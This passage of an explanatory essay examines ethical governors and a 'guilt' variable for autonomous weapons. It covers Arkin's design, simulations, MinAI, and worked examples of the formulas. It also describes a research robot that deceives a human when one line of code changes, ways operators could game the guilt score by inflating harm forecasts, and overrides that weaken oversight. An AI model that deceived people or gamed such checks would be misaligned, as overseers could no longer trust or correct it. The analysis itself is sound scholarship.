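4. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a single one applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It checks for an obligation to fire, which can come only from the rules of engagement. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
6. It searches for a weapon and an aim that would destroy the target without too much harm to civilians. If it finds them, the robot fires. Otherwise it blocks the attack.

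After the governor blocks an attack, the robot continues its mission or makes a new plan, and it reports any prohibition that the attack would have broken. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies that person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

Because the steps run in this order, military value can never outweigh a prohibition. The governor processes a command to destroy a convoy only at step 5. If the convoy is inside hospital grounds, the governor has already blocked the attack at step 4.

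Step 5 makes the governor stricter than the law. Nothing in the law obliges soldiers to kill the enemy army cook, so the governor would spare him, without being programmed to feel pity, unless the rules of engagement required an attack. But commanders could write a very broad obligation. In one of the group's simulations, the robot had to attack enemy convoys, and under a similar rule about enemy soldiers it would have to attack the cook.

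The lack of fear should help most at step 3. Commanders set the required level of certainty before the mission, and enemy fire doesn't change it. The police officers who faced the air cannon seem to have fired on weaker evidence when they were anxious. If a robot's certainty is below the required level, it can move to get a better view instead of "shooting first and asking questions later", as Arkin and colleagues put it.

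### The funeral and the convoy

In one simulation, a drone flies along a set route with permission to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside marked zones. In one zone it finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. For the demonstration, the researchers had set the control software to propose an attack on any enemy it recognised, so it proposes attacking these fighters.

The governor has evidence that the gathering is inside the zone, that the drone has identified it as an enemy force, and that it is close to a cultural landmark. One of the coded prohibitions, based on the protection that the laws of war give to cultural property, forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. The governor therefore blocks the attack at step 4, without checking whether the drone had an obligation to fire or which weapon would do least harm. The software then reports to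 the human commander which prohibition stopped the attack.

The researchers based this scene loosely on a real event in 2006, when an American drone in Afghanistan photographed a large group of Taliban at a funeral. US forces held their fire because the men were in a cemetery, following a rule much like the one in the software.

The simulated fighters survived because of where they were standing. If they had buried their friend in an open field, the same drone could have attacked them, whereas a soldier might pity mourners anywhere. The coded rule is also cruder than the law, which doesn't automatically make fighters near a cultural site immune from attack. The test shows that the logic works when the evidence is right, but it was an easy test because the researchers chose both the scene and the rule that fitted it.

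Another of the group's simulations tested step 6. The drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a taxi nearby. The software began with the weapon most likely to destroy the convoy and tried it from every position that would work. It discarded any position from which the blast would reach the hospital, which was prohibited. Among the rest, it sought the one with the fewest expected casualties and the least damage to buildings. It chose a position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allowed the attack.

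If no position had been good enough, the software would have tried less powerful weapons and blocked the attack if none passed. But it stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful way to use the most powerful acceptable weapon. A careful commander would at least have considered a missile, which might also have spared the taxi. In the group's invented figures, the missile was only 20% effective against a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb.

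The amount of acceptable harm depends on the target's military necessity, a rating of its importance from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, 3 and 4 allow a medium level, and 5 allows a high level, so a commander who rated every target 5 would face little restraint. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration. The law has no formula for proportionality, so anyone who builds a governor has to invent one.

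### Can programmers write the law as code?

Arkin and colleagues admit that their design has no direct model of compassion. They argue that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war still shows compassion towards civilians and the wounded, because lawmakers have written much of that compassion into the law. This argument covers people the law protects, but not someone like the German sunbather at Anzio.

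The rules can also conflict. In the interview *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), the philosopher criticises the Kosovo rules of engagement, which Arkin's book uses as an example. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, but another makes an enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory a legitimate target, and Matthias points out that this would include airliners. He concludes that such contradictory rules cannot bind a machine.

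Arkin's procedure can handle this contradiction because it checks prohibitions first. If the robot recognises an airliner as civilian, the ban on attacking civilians stops the attack, whatever the other rule allows. If it doesn't, it treats the airliner as an enemy aircraft, and the badly written rule could allow an attack that kills everyone on board.

Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes the design in full. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, an article sympathetic to his argument, calls some of the architecture "already dated". Programmers might now write the rules differently. CODORD, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to let people state obligations, permissions and prohibitions in ordinary English, which software would then turn into logic. One intended use is applying rules of engagement.

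Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), funded by the programme, tested language models on this kind of reasoning with *DeonticBench*, a set of 6,232 tasks that involve applying statutes and policies to particular cases. A model can also solve the tasks by translating the case into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. All eleven models struggled with the hardest tasks, and making a model reason for longer did not consistently help. Newer models may well do better. An army also doesn't need a model to interpret the law during a battle, because lawyers can check the translated rules before the mission.

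### Recognising people and things

Even a governor with perfect rules fails if its evidence is wrong. If its sensors had mistaken the girls cutting grass in Kunar for enemy fighters, as the soldiers did, the software would have recorded four fighters on a ridge, and none of its rules would have prohibited an attack.

Arkin and colleagues' design assumes that a robot can identify targets accurately and estimate how certain it is of each identification, which they said was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to eventually do this better than people, with faster computers, more kinds of sensors and data from many viewpoints. Some researchers still make the same assumption. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), which studies how an autonomous weapon could weigh ethical considerations, assumes that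 its hypothetical weapon has a trusted system for recognising targets.

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts for ASIMOV, a programme to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. ASIMOV does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" (DARPA, 2024). The programme has two phases and lasts 24 months (Keller, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*).

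*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded test. The test was probably part of the ASIMOV programme, since staff from Kitware and Duality co-wrote the paper and Duality AI (2025) announced that both companies were working on that programme. The researchers sent a simulated drone to find and mark military equipment, such as a mobile radar, with civilians in the area. They created 215 versions of the mission by varying how well hidden the target was, how many civilians there were and how close they stood.

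Each version got a difficulty score from 0 to 100. If a mission has thick fog but only light rain, the score is based on the rain, the easier condition, so that a drone cannot earn a high rating from one hard condition alone. The researchers then recorded how often the drone succeeded at each part of the job.

The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easy versions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely.

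The drone could see the bystanders, but their presence did not stop it from marking targets. A governor is meant to prevent this kind of failure, and a rule against marking targets near civilians might have been enough. The drone's ability to recognize bystanders is encouraging too, but this was one simple drone in a simulator where every person belongs to a known category. In a real war, a guerrilla may dress like a farmer, and some farmers may pick up rifles and join an attack. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow found no proof that machines are inherently unable to tell fighters from civilians, but he thought that using them against infantry or insurgents in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

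### Surrendering to a machine

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that the principle of distinction also protects soldiers who are hors de combat (out of the fight). They may still be wearing the uniform that made them targets a minute earlier.

Arkin's procedure has a branch for surrender, but it works only if the software concludes that someone has surrendered. Suppose the software fails to detect a man waving a white cloth from a trench. The evidence then never includes the statement "the target has surrendered", so the governor doesn't apply the prohibition on attacking him and moves on to step 5. The robot can correctly identify him as an enemy soldier, with complete certainty, and still kill him unlawfully. Programmers could reduce this danger by requiring positive evidence that a person is still fighting, but the weapon would then fail to attack some lawful targets.

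Soldiers in Ukraine already surrender to machines. 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a drone told three Russians on the Pokrovsk front over a loudspeaker to put down their weapons. They surrendered and followed the drone to the Ukrainian positions. The operation took two days. *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reports that a Russian drone helped a Ukrainian soldier in a hopeless position reach Russian lines and surrender.

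Ground robots have taken part in larger surrenders. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report Kyiv's account of an operation that captured more than 250 Russians. Ukrainian forces dropped robots behind enemy lines and used armoured carriers packed with explosives.

These reports are poor evidence of how often surrendering to a machine works, because both armies like to publicise enemy soldiers giving up and have little reason to publish footage of a drone killing a man who had his hands raised. People also controlled these machines. The loudspeaker drone had a pilot, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) describes the ground robots as remote-controlled. So soldiers will surrender to a machine, but there is no public evidence that a machine has recognised a surrender by itself.

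That ability will matter more as armies attack without soldiers. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the attack. Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands, so more such attacks will probably follow. A defender facing such a force would have no enemy soldier nearby to surrender to.

An autonomous machine could use a loudspeaker to help it recognise surrender. It could tell a man in his own language to drop his rifle, raise his hands and walk in a certain direction, instead of guessing what his posture means. If he walks unarmed across open ground for several minutes, that is much better evidence of surrender than a single video image. The machine could also wait while he decides.

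This method would not help a soldier who is unconscious or too badly hurt to move. The ICRC's objection that people react to wounds in too many ways to fit a standard profile is hardest to answer in these cases. Programmers could prevent the weapon from firing at anyone lying still, but healthy soldiers would soon learn to lie still when they heard it coming.

### A weapon that can only call off an attack

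Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's governor attempts too much, because judging proportionality and interpreting rules of engagement require complicated reasoning, which creates more chances for fatal mistakes. They propose a simpler system called MinAI, short for "minimally-just" artificial intelligence.

People would still choose the target. Software inside the weapon would then check for a short list of things it must not hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals, and signs of surrender, including electronic beacons. If it detected one that the attack's planners had not expected, the weapon would follow a failsafe instruction instead of the attack order. Galliott and Scholz hope that AI could prevent accidents like the one in which a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge struck a passenger train.

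One objection is that an army could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, and that planners could check suspicious markings with the Red Cross. An enemy could also try to hide a real symbol from the software. In one experiment, marks that looked like ordinary wear made an image-recognition program misidentify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Galliott and Scholz cite a later test in which a different kind of program recognised the signs every time. Both results are more than eight years old, so they are a poor guide to how easily an enemy could fool a current system.

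MinAI has an advantage over a weapon that chooses its own targets, because it can only cancel attacks. If it mistakes a barn for a hospital, the usual result is a cancelled attack, although that could endanger soldiers who needed the strike to save them.

But MinAI reacts only to protected things that the planners did not expect. If commanders know that a building is a hospital and order the strike anyway, the weapon will still attack. MinAI would therefore prevent some accidents but few deliberate crimes. It probably wouldn't have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia, since a gas station has no protected symbol.

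### Who controls the governor?

Arkin's governor can block deliberate attacks on protected targets, but people can override it. His wider design includes a responsibility advisor, software that explains to the operator what the robot may do and has the operator accept responsibility for the mission. Each coded rule has a plain-language description to help explain it to the operator, and a setting that turns it on or off. Changing the coded laws of war requires two separate permissions.

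Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor disables weapons as its guilt variable rises, but it may also allow an override. Arkin and colleagues suggest that operators who want to use the weapons again should have to explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

An override brings human emotions back into the decision. An operator who has just watched friends die could turn off the rule that stopped the robot from firing on a village. Having to sign for the override might make him hesitate, especially if he expects an investigator to read the record. The signature would deter him much less if his commanders also wanted the attack.

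In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), Matthias argues that the comparison with Watt's governor is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army controls its ethical governor but may want to make an attack that the governor would block. Matthias thinks this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible. He also argues that the design treats ethics as the correction of errors and leaves out conscience and dissent.

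"Impossible" is too strong, because armies often accept rules that put them at a disadvantage. An army that wants to avoid killing civilians has good reasons to keep its governor working. But Matthias is right that the governor offers little protection from a commander who has decided to break the law. In the interview, he says that independent outsiders should write the moral software and that anyone, including the enemy, should be able to read it. Armies are unlikely to agree, since an enemy who knew when a weapon would hold its fire could exploit that.

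A similar conflict arises in DARPA's testing programme. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, following the commander's intent is a key part of the programme. But a weapon that blocks an unlawful order goes against its commander's intent, and a good test would have to count the block as a success.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a small change can turn an ethical robot into a harmful one. They used two humanoid robots in a game with two buttons. One robot played a human who didn't know which button would win. The other knew, and about once a second it considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted the result of each action and chose the action with the highest value, *q*.

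At first the researchers set *q* = *h*, where *h* measures how well the "human" does. When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one. They then changed one line of code to *q* = *r*, the robot's own result, and the robot went straight to the winning button and ignored the "human". With *q* = −*h*, the robot tricked the "human" into losing, although it gained nothing itself.

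Arkin's governor is harder to turn into an attacker because it only checks attacks that other software proposes. But to spare hospitals, it needs data on where they are, and a government that wanted to bomb hospitals could use the same data. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering.

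Enforcing such laws would require inspecting the software. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) shows that no automatic inspector could be right about every possible program. In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer with a suspicious past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot guard must work out whether the software would ever send a train towards workers on the track, and detain the engineer if it would.

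The proof builds on a famous result in computer science, the halting problem. Suppose a program could always predict whether any other program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Similar reasoning shows that no program can always tell whether a hidden instruction will ever run.

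Englert and colleagues call their railway example artificial, and their result doesn't stop inspectors from checking a particular program if it is simple enough. Arkin's two dozen lines would be a good candidate. The software the governor relies on to determine whether a man in a trench has surrendered would be far harder to check.

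## How does a guilt variable work, and what does it add?

The ethical governor rebuilds its evidence each time the robot proposes an attack and keeps no record of its mistakes, so a drone that had just killed two civilians by accident would go through the same checks before its next attack. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, designed software with a guilt variable, a running total that rises when an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

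### Why guilt?

Arkin and Ulam started from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which includes anger, shame, guilt, compassion and gratitude. They wanted an emotion about one's own conduct, and chose guilt over shame because guilt concerns the act rather than the whole person. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* says the adaptor is meant to make an event that caused guilt less likely to happen again. Arkin and colleagues explain that compassion was harder to include because psychologists had produced few models of it that an engineer could program.

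Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office, describes an online survey in which only 49% of respondents thought guilt would be useful in a military robot. 59% thought sympathy would be useful, and 75% opposed giving a robot anger. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who already liked robots, so the figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

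### The psychology behind the formula

Arkin and Ulam took their formula from Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, psychologists at the University of Leuven. *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses* (Smits, 2003) describes how 268 students aged 17 to 19 read ten short stories about things other students had felt guilty about. In one, the student copied someone's homework. In another, a thief stole a jacket the student had borrowed. For each story, the readers said whether they would feel guilty, feel they had broken a moral or personal code, keep worrying about what they had done, and want to make amends.

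The model treats guilt as a contest between the situation and the person:

logit(*P*) = *a*(β − θ)

*P* is the probability that the person feels guilty, and logit(*P*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*). β is the situation's power to cause guilt, and θ is the person's threshold, which is low in people who feel guilty easily. The factor *a* measures how strongly *P* depends on the gap between β and θ. When β equals θ, the person has an even chance of feeling guilty.

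β is itself a weighted sum. From the students' answers, Smits and De Boeck estimated a weight of 0.245 for breaking a code, 0.591 for worrying and 0.300 for wanting to make amends, plus a constant of −0.082. The stolen jacket scored −0.077, 0.814 and 1.461 on these three components, which gives it a β of 0.82. With the *a* of 1 that the model uses for this story, a student whose threshold is zero has about a 69% chance of feeling guilty. Copying homework has a β of −0.82 and an *a* of 3, and the same student's chance falls to about 8%.

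### How the total rises

After every attack, the robot estimates what the attack destroyed and whom it hurt (a battle damage assessment), using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor compares this estimate with the governor's forecast. If the harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set tolerance, the adaptor adds guilt. With a tolerance of zero, one unexpected casualty is enough. Criticism from operators can also add guilt.

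To work out how much, the adaptor uses the right-hand side of the psychologists' formula without the logit, so the result is an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

Guilt = *a*(β − θ)

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

- **β** is the harm score for one attack.
- **β₁ to β₄** are the amounts of four kinds of harm, and **σ₁ to σ₄** are the weights that the designer gives them.
- **τ** is an extra amount that comes from the operator.
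- **θ** is a threshold that someone sets for each robot before the mission.
- ***a*** is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, which is lower for more important missions.

The adaptor adds the result to the total, which can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides it. Each class of weapons has its own limit, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the total passes a class's limit, the robot can no longer use those weapons for the rest of the mission. At the highest limit, it can't use any weapons but can still scout.

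The robot's formula looks like the one for the students' guilt, but the two have little content in common. Worrying was the most important component of the students' guilt, and the robot has nothing that corresponds to it. The designer chose the robot's weights instead of estimating them from data. Even *a* has a new meaning, since in the psychologists' model it has nothing to do with excusing people who were busy with something important.

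The change from a probability to an amount also creates a problem when a robot's threshold is higher than the harm score. The formula then gives a negative number, which would lower a total that is only supposed to rise. A programmer would have to count such results as zero.

### The published example

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor on a simulated robot helicopter that patrols between two zones. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the limit for all weapons is 100.

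In the first zone the helicopter bombs an enemy unit, after forecasting no harm to civilians or their buildings. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects that the blast has badly damaged a nearby building. The adaptor scores the attack like this:

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
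| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The points add up to 77. The published sum leaves out the threshold and the operator's extra amount, so the guilt is 0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 57.75. This exceeds the limit for the bombs, so the helicopter has to use missiles in the second zone. The missile attack also causes more civilian casualties than forecast. The total reaches 100, and the adaptor disables everything.

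Each of the two amounts of 1 represents a one-step error on a coarse scale, from a forecast of "none" to a result of "low", not a count of people or buildings. Arkin and colleagues define these two harms by what the target's importance allowed, but in practice the amounts measure how far off the forecast was.

With an infinite weight, one friendly casualty disables every weapon. The published sum treats zero times infinity as zero, but standard computer arithmetic gives an error value called "not a number". Any test of whether that value is above a limit comes out false, so an adaptor that doesn't handle this case would never disable anything.

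Arkin and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary and the prototype a "proof of concept only". Small changes to the numbers can matter a lot. The paper doesn't show how the second attack's points add up, but if the attack had killed two civilians, missed the forecast by one step and damaged no buildings, it would have raised the total by 39 points to 96.75. The helicopter would then have kept at least one of its weapons.

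The design improves the governor in one way that doesn't depend on exact numbers. The governor stops at the first weapon that passes its checks, so removing the bombs makes it check the missiles.

### The most important missions have the weakest limit

Suppose the helicopter does exactly the same harm as in its first attack, over and over. The scaling factors that Arkin and colleagues used in their tests produce these totals:

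| Importance of the mission | *a* | Total after one attack | Total after two | Attacks before all weapons are off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 154 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 115.5 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 77 | 3 |

On the most important missions, then, the robot can make a third attack of this kind after killing four civilians it did not expect to kill. Arkin and colleagues intended this, and they describe significant collateral damage as acceptable in high-priority missions without much guilt.

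Proportionality doesn't justify this leniency, because it concerns the harm the attacker expected, whereas the adaptor reacts to harm the forecast missed. An important mission doesn't make a faulty forecast less faulty or the next one more likely to be right.

Importance also counts twice. The governor already allows more collateral damage for targets rated as more important, and a higher mission rating then reduces the penalty when the damage turns out worse. A commander who rates everything as vital therefore loosens both checks.

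A better argument for leniency is that disarming a robot can also get people killed. A helicopter protecting a surrounded platoon should perhaps keep its gun after two bad strikes. But the operator can already allow that with the override, which requires someone to accept responsibility for continuing. The scaling factor permits it in advance, before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Expected deaths hardly count

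Suppose the governor correctly forecasts that an attack will kill twenty civilians and permits it because the target is valuable. At medium importance, those deaths produce only 0.75 × 20 × 1 = 15 points of guilt, while two unexpected deaths with no damage to buildings produce 39.

The guilt variable penalizes bad estimates much more than deaths. The 15 points may never be added to the total, because the adaptor adds guilt only when harm exceeds the forecast. Twenty deaths that match a forecast of twenty add nothing unless the attack also does some other harm that the forecast missed. Even if forecast deaths always counted, the robot would have to kill 134 people before it lost all its weapons.

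Arkin and colleagues can reply that the governor already handles this. They designed the variable for unintended effects only, and proportionality depends on what the attacker expected. If the governor assessed the twenty deaths correctly, the attack was lawful, and a robot that disarmed itself afterwards would treat a lawful decision as an error. That is a fair defence of the adaptor as a compliance tool. But the adaptor does not reproduce the guilt soldiers can feel about people they killed lawfully, and that guilt may make them more careful than the law requires.

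Basing the score on forecasts also lets the robot's owners avoid shutdowns by making it forecast more harm. This would backfire for a target with the lowest rating, because the governor allows no collateral damage there and would block the attack. For a target with the highest rating, the governor allows a lot of harm, so it would often still permit the attack, and the higher forecast would protect the robot from guilt later.

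### Harm the robot never learns about

In the published example, soldiers on the ground found the bodies. Without those soldiers, the robot would have had data only on the building, and its guilt total for the same attack would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75, less than a third of the published figure. Many strikes take place where no friendly troops can go and look, and bodies under rubble are hard to see from the air.

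Misidentified victims are a worse problem. Software that mistook the girls cutting grass in Kunar for fighters would probably have recorded them as enemy casualties. The attack would then have matched its forecast and added no guilt. Someone with better information would have to tell the robot what it had done. Smaller weapons would not help either, since a robot that mistakes farmers for fighters can still kill them with a chain gun.

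Each machine also keeps its own guilt total. If ten identical helicopters share a fault in their damage forecasts, each can make two bad attacks at medium importance, so the fleet can make twenty before the adaptors have disarmed it. An army could keep one total for the whole fleet, which would also make the variable useful in drones that explode on their first target. But drones already flying without a radio link would not get updates to the shared total.

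In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that software of this kind acts only after an atrocity. That is true, so only the governor can protect the first victims. LaGrandeur also doubts that a robot could learn much from one mistake, because few battlefield situations are alike. But the adaptor takes the bombs away whatever the next target looks like, so it doesn't depend on situations being similar. The objection applies better to a part of the design that Arkin and colleagues had not built, in which a review after the mission would turn the causes of the guilt into new prohibitions.

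Because the adaptor can only take weapons away, its errors make the robot fire less, but they can still do harm. An enemy who knew about the limit could fake reports of civilian deaths to disarm the robot just before an assault.

### Would a plain rule do the same?

An engineer could replace the formula with a single instruction to stop after two bad estimates. In the published example, the robot would lose its last weapon at the same moment as under the formula. The instruction would also need memory, but only to store a count from zero to two.

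The formula does make distinctions that the simple count does not. If one attack were two steps worse than forecast for both casualties and buildings, it would add at least 112.5 points at medium importance and disarm the robot at once. If an attack were one step worse for buildings alone, it would add 18.75 points, and the sixth such attack would disarm the robot. Disabling weapons class by class also leaves the robot partly usable after a first mistake.

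These features are sensible, but they don't require a theory of guilt. Many countries give drivers penalty points, more for dangerous driving than for slight speeding, and take away their licence when the points reach a limit. A few written rules could do the same for a robot: no bombs after one attack that unexpectedly kills a civilian, and no weapons at all after two such attacks or any friendly casualty. A commander could read these rules and know what the robot would do, which is harder with a formula that has four weights, a threshold and a scaling factor.

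The best reason for either version is that repeated underestimates of harm are statistical evidence of a faulty damage forecaster. Suppose 5% of robots have a faulty forecaster that badly underestimates harm in half of all attacks, while a sound one does so in 2% of them. If this happens in a robot's first attack, the chance that its forecaster is faulty rises from 5% to about 57%. If it happens again in the second, the chance rises to about 97%. These figures are invented, but they show why two bad surprises in a row are a good reason to stop, and why the importance of the mission should not change the count. The adaptor counts only bad forecasts, but over months of use an army would have to count the good ones too, because even a sound forecaster is sometimes wrong.

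Arkin and colleagues' scenario shows that the weapons switch off when the total passes the limits, but it doesn't compare the formula with a plain rule, so whether the formula works better remains untested. Researchers could test this by running the same simulated robot through thousands of missions with the governor alone, with the governor and a two-mistake rule, and with the governor and the adaptor, then comparing the number of civilians harmed and justified attacks missed.

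### "Guilt" or "weapons disabler"?

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, objects to calling the variable "guilt". The variable is a single number, and the robot stops firing when that number gets too high. Sharkey (2012) suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral term in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. He calls "guilt" a Trojan term because it implies qualities the software lacks, such as awareness of its obligations and the ability to bear responsibility. He worries that lawmakers and generals will believe that a robot has a conscience and approve weapons they would otherwise reject.

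Sharkey borrows part of his argument from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who warned his colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. McDermott suggested calling the code something like G0034 instead and seeing whether people still believed that it understood.

Arkin and colleagues had already answered part of this in a footnote, where they explain that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable and does not mean that the robot has "any internal sense of guilt as a human might". But they are less careful in the main text, where they describe the shutdown, in which software switches off a missile launcher, as "being willing and able to throw down one's arms".

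The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also defends the word "guilt" on philosophical grounds. It uses "machine guilt" for an internal state that prompts a robot to revise how it represents situations in which it chose wrongly. It argues that human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors, so a machine state with the same function should be called guilt too. The adaptor doesn't meet that standard, because after its first attack the helicopter has fewer weapons but recognises targets and forecasts damage exactly as it did before.

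The adaptor also doesn't much resemble guilt as Arkin and Ulam meant it. They chose guilt over shame because guilt concerns a specific act, but the adaptor adds civilian deaths and damaged buildings into one total without recording which act added which points. When the total passes the limit, the robot can no longer use its weapons for any purpose, which is more like a judgment on the robot as a whole than on a particular act.

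Sharkey's objection to the name also has a practical basis, because the word "guilt" makes the design's biggest gap harder to notice. Someone who hears that a robot feels more guilt as it kills more civilians will assume that twenty deaths count for more than two. If the variable were described as a penalty score for underestimated damage, the same person would immediately ask what happens when the forecast is right.

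A later project comes close to running McDermott's test. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) reused the guilt formula, *a*(β − θ), for robots that play games with children or help older people sort pills, and called the result empathy. It would help a robot choose between ethical theories that recommend different actions, for example when deciding whether to lose a game on purpose to cheer up a child. The weights and inputs would differ, but nothing in the formula is specific to either emotion.

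That project moved the work away from weapons. As of late 2026, no army has publicly said that it uses the adaptor or anything like it.

### Guilt between players

Other researchers have modelled guilt to explain why people cooperate. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, found that guilt can increase cooperation by inhibiting defection and correcting it when it occurs.

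In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), each player has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one after each wrong. When the counter reaches the player's threshold, the player gives up some of its payoff, γ, to lower it, and may also switch from defecting to cooperating. Some players have an infinite threshold and never feel guilty. Others have a threshold of zero and feel guilty after a single defection. Over time, players tend to copy those who are doing well, so successful strategies spread.

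The adaptor also has a counter and a threshold, but its total can't fall during a mission, whereas the players can reduce their guilt by punishing themselves or, in some versions, by apologising. Arkin and colleagues knew of a psychological model with a similar feature, in which someone who feels guilty avoids the person they hurt until they have a chance to repair the harm. A robot that has bombed a house cannot repair it, so a total that only rises is the safer choice for a weapon.

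In the games, guilt can put the player who has it at a disadvantage. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3, γ is 1, and a game lasts ten rounds. Two players who defect once, feel guilty and then cooperate finish with 17 points each, while two who always defect finish with 0. But if a guilty player meets one who always defects, the guilty player finishes with −10 and the defector with 27.

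For this reason, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues argue in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* for "social" guilt, which a player feels only if the other player feels guilty too. In their model, every player played against every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues added networks, in which players meet only their neighbours, and found that guilt could then persist without this condition, because guilt-prone players form clusters that protect them from defectors. Non-social guilt also takes less effort, since players don't have to work out what others feel.

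*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) suggests that designers could build guilt into future artificial agents to improve cooperation. That could make sense for software agents that trade or share resources, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can return favours. A drone and the civilian below it have no such repeated, reciprocal relationship.

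Social guilt, which rises only when the other side shows guilt too, would be especially dangerous in a weapon. The weapon would be least restrained against the most ruthless enemies, so the civilians living among them would have the least protection. The laws of war protect civilians however badly their own side behaves, so an army may not bomb a village because the enemy has bombed one without remorse.

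## Could a fear-like mechanism make a weapon hold its fire?

Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable reacts only after an attack has gone wrong. A fear-like mechanism would raise a danger signal beforehand and steer the weapon away from a bad outcome, so it could prevent harm in the first attack as well as in later ones. Whether the weapon held its fire would depend on what engineers built it to avoid. A danger signal tied to killing civilians would favor waiting until the target was clearly identified, whereas one tied to the weapon's own destruction would favor shooting anyone who might be about to attack it.

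### A simple firing rule

Suppose a robot is guarding a road, and a man walks towards it with a long tube on his shoulder. The tube could be a rocket launcher or a drainpipe. Let *p* be the chance that the man is hostile, *L* the loss from sparing a hostile man, and *C* the loss from killing a civilian.

If the robot fires, it makes a mistake only if the man is a civilian, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it holds fire, it makes a mistake only if he is hostile, so the expected loss is *pL*. Firing has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to:

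*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

| Loss from killing a civilian (*C*) | Loss from sparing a hostile man (*L*) | The robot fires only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.20 |

Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so dividing *L* by ten has the same effect as multiplying *C* by ten. The numbers are invented, and the rule models an incentive rather than any weapon in use.

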